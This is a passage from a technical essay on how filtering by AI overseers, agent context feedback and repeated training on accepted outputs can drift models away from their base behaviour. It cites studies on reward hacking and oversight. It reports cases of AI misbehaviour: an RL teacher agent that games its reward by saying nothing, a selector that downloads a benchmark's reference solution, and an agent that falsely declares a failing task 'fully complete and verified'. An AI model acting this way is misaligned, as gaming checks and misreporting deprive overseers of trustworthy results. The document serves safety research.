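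The proof counts the bits of information the entrant receives. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is $\eta$, the best score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, and the entrant learns only when it improved and to what value. So little information could have led the entrant to only a few different submissions, and a large enough test set is accurate on all of them at once. With $k$ plain accept-or-reject verdicts, there can be up to $2^k$ different histories, so the same argument guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is also the rate the attack achieves.

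For an AI overseer, the test set corresponds to whatever stays the same between verdicts, such as a suite of automatic tests or the scoring model's weights. A proposer can overfit to these by favouring whatever passed before, even if it doesn't intend an attack.

In practice, the damage may be much smaller than the worst case. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a real competition, where public scores were based on 3,600 test items. They suggest that people who use the test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

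The Ladder protects less well against an entrant with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several copies of an AI model that submit proposals to the same overseer and share the verdicts would create the same problem.

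## Long agent episodes, where accepted steps shape later proposals

In the migration, before proposing each command, the model rereads its log, which holds every command the overseer has accepted. A model trained to imitate engineers tends to match the care or sloppiness of the commands in its log. Accepting a command therefore changes the base distribution for every later step.

Suppose the model was trained on logs from two kinds of engineer. Careful engineers take a shortcut at 30% of steps and hasty ones at 70%, and 99% of the logs come from careful engineers. If the model predicts well, it follows Bayes' rule, so each shortcut in the log of a run multiplies the odds that the engineer is hasty by 7/3, and each careful command divides them by 7/3. Without an overseer, about 1% of runs turn out hasty, the same share as in the training logs.

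With an overseer who likes speed, the bar passes every shortcut and 28% of the careful commands. At first, half of all proposals pass, and about 61% of the accepted commands are shortcuts. Shortcuts outnumber careful commands in the log, so the odds of a hasty engineer keep rising. After about 23 steps on average, the log looks more like a hasty engineer's than a careful one's. The share of shortcuts among accepted commands then rises towards 89%, and nearly all runs end up hasty. If the log did not influence later proposals, the share would stay at 61% for the whole migration.

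The usual measurements do not reveal this drift. Once the model proposes mostly shortcuts, 78% of its proposals pass, and each step adds only 0.24 nats instead of 0.69. The whole run applies about half of the 69.3 nats that 100 top-half filters would. An auditor who watched only the acceptance rate would conclude that the overseer was becoming more lenient. If the overseer instead kept the top half of proposals at every step, the agent would end up taking only shortcuts.

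The chain rule for KL divergence still holds, because it compares each step with what the base model would propose after the same log. Hasty runs made up 1% of the base distribution over complete runs, so making them the norm adds only about $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, of KL divergence.

### Keeping only good answers in the context

Yu and colleagues use this feedback on purpose. In their method, reward-filtered sequential best-of-$n$, a model answers a question and a reward model scores the answer. The method adds the answer to the context for the next attempt only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. After $n$ attempts, it returns the highest-scoring answer. Ordinary best-of-$n$ makes all $n$ attempts in parallel, with only the question in context.

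Their theory treats the training text as the work of several kinds of writer. The model's next answer $y$, given a context $h$, follows a weighted average of what each writer $\tau$ would produce:

$$P_0(y \mid h) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau \mid h)\, \pi_\tau(y).$$

The weight $w(\tau \mid h)$ is the probability that writer $\tau$ produced the context $h$. If high-scoring answers come mostly from one writer, adding a few of them to the context shifts nearly all the weight to that writer. Parallel best-of-$n$ keeps sampling from the original mixture, where that writer may be rare.

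Let $M$ be the number of samples that parallel best-of-$n$ needs, and $M^*$ the number it would need if it could sample from the best writer alone. Let $\bar n$ be the number of attempts it takes to collect enough accepted answers to identify that writer. Up to logarithmic factors, the sequential method needs

$$M^* + \sqrt{\bar n\,(M - M^*)}$$

samples when $M$ is larger than $\bar n$. With $M$ at a million, $M^*$ at 1,000 and $\bar n$ at 100, this comes to about 11,000. On an easy question, where $M$ is smaller than $\bar n$, the guarantee is no better than for parallel sampling, because the search would be over before the context had filled.

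Yu and colleagues tried the method with two small Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics and science questions, keeping at most three accepted answers in the context. It beat parallel best-of-$n$ at equal numbers of samples, although on three of the five sets the other methods gradually caught up at large numbers of samples. Their main prompt also asked the model to criticize its earlier solutions, which could have explained the gain, but the advantage remained when they gave both methods nearly identical instructions.

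On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, acceptance thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 worked about equally well. A threshold of 0.9 let too many poor solutions into the context, while 0.99 rejected so many solutions that the method lost much of its advantage over parallel sampling.

A fixed bar also did better than always keeping the three best answers so far, especially with few samples. On a hard problem the three best answers may all be wrong, and the model then tends to repeat their mistake. A fixed bar leaves the context empty until an answer clears it. This favours threshold acceptance, provided the bar is high.

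It also depends on the scores being right. When the reward model judged only final results, accuracy fell slightly at the largest budgets, and Yu and colleagues suspect overoptimization. They warn that a flawed reward model would keep in the context answers that exploit its flaws, and that those answers would lead the model to generate more like them.

The mixture limits how likely the context can make any answer. The context can only shift weight between writers, so no answer becomes likelier than it is for the writer most inclined to give it. In the migration, where hasty engineers start with a weight of 1%, the log can make a proposal at most 100 times likelier. How reassuring this limit is depends on which writers the mixture contains and how little weight the worst of them start with.

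### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an ideal imitator's mixture contains a great deal. They consider an agent that maximizes a flawed reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of a model that imitates people. Developers commonly train language models with a KL penalty of this kind.

An agent can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator was trained on too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that matches the imitator exactly will also take the action 1% of the time, so its KL divergence is zero from the imitator but infinite from the people.

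Their main theorem concerns an imitator that does perfect Bayesian prediction. It weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives each one a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that computes it. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the first migration to a new kind of server. Take any level of reward $v$ below the maximum that the agent could achieve. When $E$ happens, there is a policy $\pi$ that earns more than $v$ from then on, and the proof bounds its divergence from the imitator by

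$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P_0) \;\le\; d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,P_0(h)\big) \quad \text{bits}.$$

$K$ denotes the length of the shortest program that does a given computation. $K(U)$ is the length for computing the reward function, $K(E)$ is the length for recognizing the event, and the last term is the length for computing a number that sets the reward target. $P_0(h)$ is the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code that searches for a good policy.

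The proof pairs each hypothesis about people with a modified copy that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts that people will pursue the reward. The copy's program is longer by $\Delta$, the number of bits on the right-hand side, so its prior weight is smaller by a factor of at most $2^\Delta$. Data from before $E$ cannot favour the original over the copy, so when $E$ happens, the copies together still hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. A policy that behaves as the copies predict therefore has a divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, however long it runs.

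More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also imitate people until such an event occurs, saving its KL allowance for that moment.

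The bound is less worrying for a top-half filter. Even 50 bytes of code is 400 bits, four times the 100 bits that the filters apply over the migration. The agent in the theorem can also use its whole allowance on one very unlikely action, whereas a top-half filter at most doubles the probability of any action and cannot carry over unused selection to later steps. The filter would need at least 400 steps to make a behaviour with a starting weight of $2^{-400}$ likely, and the overseer's scores would have to favour that behaviour at nearly every step.

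Such a change could still happen gradually. Suppose a strange strategy begins with actions that ordinary engineers take half the time. Each of these actions that enters the log doubles the odds that the strange strategy is at work. Once the odds are even, the model proposes the strategy's later actions about half the time, including some that no engineer would take. A filter that doubles the probability of those actions can then accept them every time.

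### The teacher who stopped talking

No real model is a perfect Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

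Mixtral also served as the agent's base distribution. Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty from the agent's reward for each nat of divergence from it, but the researchers found this penalty hard to tune. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They instead built a network that limited total divergence over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats and chose how much of that to use on each token.

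With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many fit into 256 tokens, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more.

The agent used most of its nats in the first few replies, because a silent teacher is unlikely at the start of a conversation. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent needed almost no more nats to continue. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent could not make every turn empty, but it used nearly all of them on the same strategy and had moderate success.

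The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare the conversations. It judged plain Mixtral the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% of those with the 20-nat agent. It also rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82% of comparisons.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them.

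Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens, kept the total KL budget the same and trained the agents further. This halved the average divergence per token, but the share of empty turns did not fall. It stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Once an agent has switched to silence, staying silent adds very little divergence, and a longer conversation leaves more time to do so. The researchers therefore advise developers to count the total KL divergence of an episode, not the divergence per token.

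The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The agent pushed its base model into silence, a simple pattern that people would not follow, with only a small total departure from the base model's behavior. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns, so the result doesn't show that an agent can generally reach reward-maximizing strategies with such a small departure. The researchers describe the outcome as bad, though not catastrophic. They also propose a different kind of imitator, which asks for help when it is unsure what people would do.

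The agent was a trained optimizer that could look ahead and plan its use of resources, while an overseer with a fixed acceptance threshold does not plan. But the overseer would not need to plan if it accepted silence more often than speech, because each accepted silence would make the next one more likely, as with the shortcuts in the migration log.

### Choosing among eight actions at every turn

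*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with modern agents that had a much better outcome. At each turn of a task, one model proposes $N$ actions and a second model selects one. The agent carries out only that action, and both the action and its result enter the context.

The researchers used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include repairing software and configuring servers. Either K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) or Qwen3.6 (35 billion) made the proposals. The selector was either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both of which do better on this benchmark than the models they supervised. The researchers ran each combination of models four times per task and compared the results with attempts that had no selector.

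| Proposing model | Candidates per turn | Tasks passed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | about 41 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34 to 37 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | about 40 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | about 34 |

K2-Horizon did 1.2 percentage points worse with eight candidates than with four, but each figure rests on 712 attempts, so the gap could easily be chance. The improvement required the models together to produce about four to nine times as many tokens per attempt.

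The selectors preferred actions that edited a file or ran a test over those that only read something, and avoided repeating failed commands. A third model checked a sample of attempts on 36 hard tasks and found repetitive loops in 24% of K2-Horizon's attempts without a selector, compared with roughly 8 to 10% with one. Loops may well come from harmful feedback, in which a failed command in the context makes the same command more likely to come up again. Selection seems to have interrupted that feedback here. Even failed attempts showed fewer bad behaviors with a selector than without one.

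This adds up to a lot of selection over a full run. At $N = 8$, each turn contributes at most $\ln 8 - 7/8 \approx 1.20$ nats, so a run of 34 turns has a nominal bound of about 41 nats. The density ratio of a complete run can reach $8^{34} = 2^{102}$, slightly more than the $2^{100}$ of the migration with its top-half filters. The true divergence is probably well below the bound, since the candidates often resemble one another. In one published example, five of the eight candidates would have rerun a command that had just failed. Selection also shortened these runs, which would otherwise have lasted about 70 turns and had a bound of 84 nats.

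Bhandari and colleagues then looked for cheating in all 2,300 attempts that passed. Another DeepSeek model examined each one, with access to the tests and the reference solution, and flagged 17. Four were among the 430 passes without a selector (0.9%) and 13 among the 1,870 with one (0.7%). Of those 13, nine came from runs with four candidates and four from runs with eight, so the number didn't grow with $N$. With so few cases, the comparison could easily miss a moderate change in either direction, but it rules out a large increase in this kind of cheating on these tasks.

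In one of the 13 cases, the selector itself chose the shortcut. At turn 21, it picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, on the grounds that the code probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

A more ordinary failure shows how one accepted step can weaken later checks. Qwen3.6 had to merge user data from three sources and report any conflicts under the names source_a, source_b and source_c. Five of its eight candidates wrote a script with the right names but did not run it. Kimi-K3, the selector, chose a candidate that used the names a, b and c because it would also run its script immediately. The agent later tested the report against those wrong names, and the report passed. Kimi-K3 accepted the submission as "fully complete and verified", but it failed the real test.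 Without a selector, Qwen3.6 had passed this task in all four attempts.

These results do not directly test threshold acceptance, because the selector always looked for the best of $N$ actions. It was also instructed to favour real progress and avoid repetition. An overseer with a fixed threshold might accept another harmless file read at every turn, and the agent might then take as long as it did without a selector. The selectors were also stronger than the models they supervised, while developers who rely on mild selection for safety may have selectors weaker than the models they supervise.

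### When the overseer reads the same history

An overseer that follows a long task also has a context, which can affect its scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy scored each version and suggested improvements. People graded the essays by the same criteria, and no one saw more than one version from the same series of revisions.

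The model's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while the human scores ended lower. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without its history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflated scores came from the shared history.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. The gap between the judge and the human graders was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of rounds, and it widened when that number rose from one to three. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that two copies of one model with the same context misread the criteria in the same way. The problem was milder with GPT-4, whose essays improved in later rounds according to the human graders.

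This procedure has no filter, because every revision goes forward. It is still relevant to threshold acceptance, because if the judge's scores rise as the shared history grows, a threshold that was strict in the first round may let through nearly anything by the fifth. Hiding the history from the overseer would prevent this, but the overseer then couldn't tell whether a command had already failed.

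The terminal agents did not show this problem on a large scale, even though their selectors read the whole transcript. It may have helped that the selector was a different model from the proposer, that it did not see the proposer's private reasoning, and that the transcript contained real output from the computer, which is harder to misjudge than an essay's style.

Testing an agent's real output does not ensure progress on the real task when the agent is optimizing that output. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly revise code and measure each version with a test that takes little compute. The measured score improved without any improvement on the real task in 73.8% of the runs that optimized programs for graphics processors and in 46.8% of the runs on a set of algorithm-design problems.

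These rates are far above the 0.7% for the terminal agents, but they include any gain on the proxy test without a real gain, whether or not the agent cheated. After each revision, the agents also saw the score they were trying to raise, as with repeated selection against a rising threshold. In the terminal tasks, the official test ran only once, at the end.

### What approving single steps prevents

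In the data-merging task, an early choice made a later check too easy. That was an accident, but training can teach a model to make such choices routinely. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through at least two steps, all of them necessary. They designed MONA to prevent this by relying on the overseer's judgement of each step instead of the step's observed later consequences.

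One of their experiments resembles the data-merging failure. A Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as a set in which every case had the same answer. Almost any code could then pass. The model's measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was much better.

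The difference arises because ordinary training rewards the first step, writing a trivial test, when the code later passes the test, while MONA rewards that step only according to how good the overseer thinks the test is. The overseer doesn't have to notice that the test is a trick, as long as a trivial test scores no better than a thorough one.

This protection depends on keeping later results out of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies how the way approval is constructed affects the protection, especially when approval depends partly on what the agent's actions achieved. It uses another of the original experiments, in which an agent in a simple grid world can block a camera and collect the same reward twice.

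Approving steps one at a time wouldn't have stopped shortcuts from building up in the migration log, because each shortcut scored well by itself. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix such errors and that developers need better oversight for them. They also expect the agent to perform worse under MONA, since it will not learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. They do not recommend the method for present-day systems.

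MONA also acts on training rewards, so it does not remove a bad step from the context once an overseer has accepted it. If an overseer accepts a weak test by chance, the model still writes its code to pass that test, and an overseer who sees the code pass has little reason to reject it.

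## Training repeatedly on accepted outputs

When an episode ends, its log stops influencing the model, and the next migration starts from the same base distribution. That changes if the company trains the model on the commands the overseer accepted. The filter then affects what the model proposes in every later migration, including those with no overseer.

In each round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the current model writes several outputs for each of many prompts, and the overseer filters them. The developers then train the model to predict the accepted outputs, just as it was earlier trained to predict human text. This raises the probability of the accepted outputs, and the rejected ones lose probability only because the total has to stay at 1. The next round filters outputs from the newly trained model.

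### An ideal learner

Suppose the developers collect unlimited samples and the model matches the accepted outputs exactly. If $a_k(y)$ is the probability that the overseer accepts output $y$ in round $k$, then

$$P_{k+1}(y) = \frac{P_k(y)\,a_k(y)}{\sum_z P_k(z)\,a_k(z)}.$$

Training repeatedly on accepted outputs follows the same formula as repeatedly reviewing a single proposal, so the same results apply. With a consistent overseer and a fixed threshold, the first round produces the base distribution conditioned on passing, and later rounds change nothing. If the overseer instead keeps the top half of each new model's outputs, repeated training moves the model towards the output the overseer rates highest among all those the base model could write. If the overseer is inconsistent, training moves the model towards the outputs most likely to be accepted.

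Training on accepted outputs greatly reduces the number of proposals needed. Reviewers filtering a fixed pool need about a million proposals to end up with 1,000 outputs that have survived ten halvings. A training loop needs 2,000 per round, or 20,000 in total, because each new model already produces outputs like those that survived the previous round.

The reduction in samples is larger for the script that silently drops malformed records, which reviewers accept slightly more often than the honest one. It made up 93% of the survivors after 100 reviews, but so few proposals survived that most companies would have been put off. A training loop reaches the same 93% while accepting at least 90% of outputs in every round, so the filter never appears to have much effect. Keeping 1,000 outputs per round takes about 108,000 samples in total, compared with 2.5 million to get 1,000 survivors from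 100 successive reviews.

Developers who want the top half usually rank a small batch, since they don't know the model's true median. Anil and colleagues work out what this implicitly rewards. If the developers keep the best $K$ of $M$ outputs, one that beats a share $F$ of the model's outputs gets accepted with probability

$$a = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \binom{M-1}{k} F^{\,M-1-k}(1-F)^k,$$

and the implicit reward is the logarithm of $a$. For the best two of four, $a = 3F^2 - 2F^3$. An output better than 70% of the others then gets through 78% of the time, and one better than only 30% still gets through 22% of the time. Ranking small batches therefore behaves like a wavering overseer, even if every score is exact.

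### When passing depends on luck

A pass/fail test stops adding selection after one round only if the output alone decides the result. For an agent, the environment also affects the result. Suppose the migration's final test is perfectly consistent but the network connection sometimes fails. Runs that log every malformed record take longer and finish 90% of the time, while runs that silently drop them finish 99% of the time. Neither kind is ever certain to pass, so each round of training multiplies the odds of silently dropping records by 1.1, as the wavering reviewers did.

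Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved where a loop of this kind ends. In reward-weighted regression, an agent acts, and developers train it to imitate its own actions, giving each one a weight equal to the return that followed (the sum of later rewards, discounted by delay). Keeping each action with a probability proportional to its return has the same effect on average. Let $Q_n(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi_n$, and let $V_n(s)$ be the average of $Q_n$ over the actions that policy takes. The exact update is

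$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q_n(s,a)}{V_n(s)}.$$

Actions with above-average returns become more likely. Štrupl and colleagues show that the expected return never falls in any state and that the policy converges to an optimal one. The argmax is over all policies in the environment rather than single actions. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining gap to the optimum shrinks at least geometrically.

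The theorem assumes positive rewards, a starting policy that gives every action some probability in every state, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously. It also assumes that the expected returns are known and that the learner can represent any policy exactly. The researchers expect a neural network to reach a local optimum at best.

A strategy's rarity under the base distribution offers little protection against an ideal loop. With a factor of 1.1 per round, a strategy that starts at 1 in a billion needs about 217 rounds to reach even odds, only about three times as many as the silent script, which starts at 1 in 1,000. The factor depends heavily on where the developer sets the zero point for returns. Returns of 1 and 2 double the odds each round, but adding 10 to both reduces the shift to 9%.

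### Picking one image in four

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop that nobody designed. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for a prompt, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets that train later models. In their model of this, a user sees $K$ images and picks image $x_i$ with probability

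$$\frac{e^{r(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}},$$

where $r$ is the reward, a number for how much people like the image. One round can make an image at most $K$ times likelier. As $K$ grows, a round comes closer to multiplying every image's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescaling, so $t$ rounds multiply it by $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $1/t$ gives the same distribution.

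If $r^*$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach, the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r^*}}.$$

The loop therefore keeps changing the model as long as the model's outputs differ in reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the base distribution restricted to outputs with reward $r^*$, if the base model gives those outputs a positive probability and the learner can represent any distribution. As with repeated ranking, the rarer those outputs were under the base distribution, the further the model ends up from it.

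The best-of-two version is in commercial use. Sessa and colleagues train a model to imitate the better of two outputs from an "anchor", a lagging copy of the model that they keep moving forward. If the imitation is perfect, moving the anchor $M$ times is equivalent to picking the best of $2^M$ outputs from the original model. The KL divergence from the original is then close to $M \ln 2 - 1$ once $M$ is more than a few. On a summarization task, reward levelled off for models that learned to imitate the best of 4, 8 or 16 outputs from the original model, but kept rising for the moving-anchor version. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with a moving anchor, its KL divergence from the original rose linearly, much as the formula predicts.

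Google used the method for several open models, including Gemma 1.1. The researchers consider it an advantage that developers don't have to choose a penalty strength in advance. This is a drawback for someone who wants to limit total selection, because the loop has no natural stopping point. An additional KL penalty ties the model to the anchor, but the anchor moves with the model, so the penalty slows the drift without bounding it.

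### Finite samples and imperfect fitting

Real loops train on a limited number of outputs. Suppose the developers keep 1,000 per round and the learner reproduces their frequencies exactly. The silent script starts at 1 in 1,000, so the first batch has about a one in three chance of containing no copy of it, in which case it never returns. Over the whole loop, it takes over about 18% of the time and otherwise dies out. With 10,000 outputs per round it takes over about 86% of the time, and with 100,000 it nearly always does. More data makes the outcome more certain, even when the outcome is bad. Unlike this learner, a language model can recover a lost behaviour, because it leaves some probability on things it has not seen lately.

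Fitting errors can stop the loop early or push it much too far. Suppose again that the base model's scores follow a standard normal distribution and the overseer keeps the top half in each round. The ideal learner reproduces the accepted scores exactly. A cruder learner fits a normal curve to them, matching either their average and spread or only their average.

| Learner | Average score after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
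|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.80 | 1.65 | 3.37 |
| Normal curve, matches average and spread | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Normal curve, matches average only | 0.80 | 2.39 | 7.98 |

The learner in the second row loses variety so quickly that its average score never rises more than 2.01 standard deviations above the base model's. The learner in the third row keeps its full variety, and its average rises by 0.80 standard deviations every round, reaching about eight after ten rounds. An exact top-half filter can at most double an output's probability, so ten of them can make an output at most 1,024 times as likely. The third-row learner exceeds the one-round limit in the first round because it gives rare high scores more probability than they had among the accepted outputs.

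The safety argument has a serious gap because the $1/q$ bound on hidden harm covers only the outputs that the overseer accepts, not what a model writes after generalizing from them.

Selection by an exact test can also continue long after it should have stopped if the model fits the accepted outputs imperfectly. Suppose a model solves programming problems by two methods, equally often, and solutions pass 80% of the time with the first and 60% with the second. After one round, an ideal learner would write only passing solutions, using the two methods in a ratio of 4 to 3, and further rounds would change nothing. A real model probably learns which method to use more easily than it learns to avoid all mistakes. If the pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of the first method by 4/3. That method accounts for 95% of solutions after ten rounds and 99.7% after twenty, even though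 the second method still passes 60% of the time.

### Loss of diversity

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a similar decline in mathematical reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen and Phi models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. This happened under five training recipes, including two that penalized models for diverging from the original model. Before the drop, the models had been losing access to distinct ways of solving the problems.

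Huang and colleagues prove that, while accuracy holds up, the common training algorithms are very likely to concentrate nearly all of a problem's probability on one strategy. They also prove that good accuracy over a varied set of problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies, so accuracy must eventually fall. A penalty of fixed weight can't always prevent the concentration. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to that weight, the optimum still puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy.

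In their remedy, a separate model first writes short descriptions of different solution methods. Training then covers all the methods and restrains any that begins to dominate. This outperformed the other recipes by up to 13.4 percentage points. Their algorithms also make rejected outputs less likely, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on accepted outputs, may lose variety more slowly.

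Ferbach and colleagues observed this loss in images. They started with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and scored its pictures with a separate classifier. When the reward was the classifier's probability for "airplane", nearly all the pictures were airplanes after ten rounds, as expected. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. This reward favours no class by design, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal.

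De-duplication is a simple way to preserve variety. Anil and colleagues used it when generating molecules, keeping one copy of each valid structure however often it came up, which makes the implicit reward higher for rarer structures. But if 900 of 1,000 passing scripts are identical and the other 100 all differ, de-duplication raises each of those 100 from 0.1% of the training data to about 1%. If one of them has a hidden flaw, the developers have made that script about ten times more likely, on top of whatever the filter did. Preserving variety this way therefore gives up some of the protection that comes from staying close to the base distribution.

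### Mixing in original data

Another remedy is to keep training on some of the original data. Let $\lambda$ be the amount of curated output for each unit of data from the reference distribution $P_0$. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that, after any number of rounds,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_0) \le -\ln\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big).$$

The condition means that curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the mixture, or less than a quarter when users choose among four images. The average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than under the reference distribution, so the loop keeps some of its benefit.

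A short argument gives something stronger than the theorem. Let $R_t$ be the largest density ratio after $t$ rounds. Curation multiplies any probability by at most $K$, so

$$R_{t+1} \le \frac{1 + \lambda K R_t}{1+\lambda}.$$

Starting from $R_0 = 1$, $R$ never exceeds $1/(1 - \lambda(K-1))$. The bound on hidden harm therefore holds for any number of rounds, with this value replacing $1/q$.

By the same reasoning, the dividing line for a top-half filter is 50% accepted outputs in the training data. At 40%, no output ever becomes more than three times likelier than it was under the base model. At 60%, that limit no longer holds. If the base model writes the highest-ranked output once in a million times, that output's share grows by about a fifth every round. After about 66 rounds, it makes up 60% of everything the model writes.

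In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers kept one generated image in 20. Using two real images for every curated one kept the ten classes roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. If each curated image was chosen from a group of 20, the theorem would guarantee stability only with at least 19 real images for every curated one, so the loop stayed stable without that guarantee.

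That stability depends on who does the curating. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) ran a similar loop in which attackers chose some of the pictures, and adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. People's preferences may also change with what the models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses that case and finds a risk that preferences drift along with the model, with some loss of diversity. It treats the choice and amount of reference data as the way to steer where the loop settles.

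### Where each round starts

Language-model developers have used these loops since at least 2022, when Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR. They had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated this. ReST, from Google DeepMind in 2023, raised its reward threshold from one training step to the next, which moves a loop towards an argmax. Sessa and colleagues note that RAFT, another 2023 method, and Meta's Llama 2 both used fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ outputs.

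Current pipelines often combine filtering with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a Tencent model for robots that went through supervised fine-tuning, two stages of reinforcement learning, and then rejection-sampling fine-tuning on reasoning data.

Developers of these pipelines have to choose which checkpoint to train on the accepted outputs. STaR restarted from the original pretrained model in every round to avoid overfitting. Restarting removes fitting errors that have built up in the weights, but it doesn't remove the selection, which is in the data. An ideal learner matches its training set from any starting point. So if the outputs come from a model that has been through nine rounds of halving, a fresh copy of the base model that learns the tenth batch perfectly ends up as far from the base distribution as the old model would have. To reset the selection,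 developers would have to sample from the base model again.

### Retraining the judge

So far the overseer's standards have stayed fixed or varied at random, but developers often retrain the overseer too. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then trains to score highly on the reward model's predictions. In each simulated round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers and compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model learned from those comparisons, and a 410-million-parameter language model trained to raise its scores from that smaller model.

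In the first round, the true score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted from the original model kept positive true scores at those distances. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A version that discarded old comparisons, and so had no more data than in the first round, also improved substantially, so the larger dataset explains only part of the gain. New comparisons also train the judge on answers that the current model writes. Gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

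The model that each round started from made a large difference here, unlike for an ideal learner that trains on filtered data. When Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original model each round, the earlier models' answers influenced only the judge, and the new model began at a KL divergence of zero. When they continued from the latest model, divergence accumulated. A model that had overoptimized early did not recover, and average true scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but could not recover the worst runs.

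*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compared agents trained against a frozen reward model with agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them. The agents with the frozen model did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Even when the reward model kept learning, true performance sometimes fell for a while as the model's scores rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

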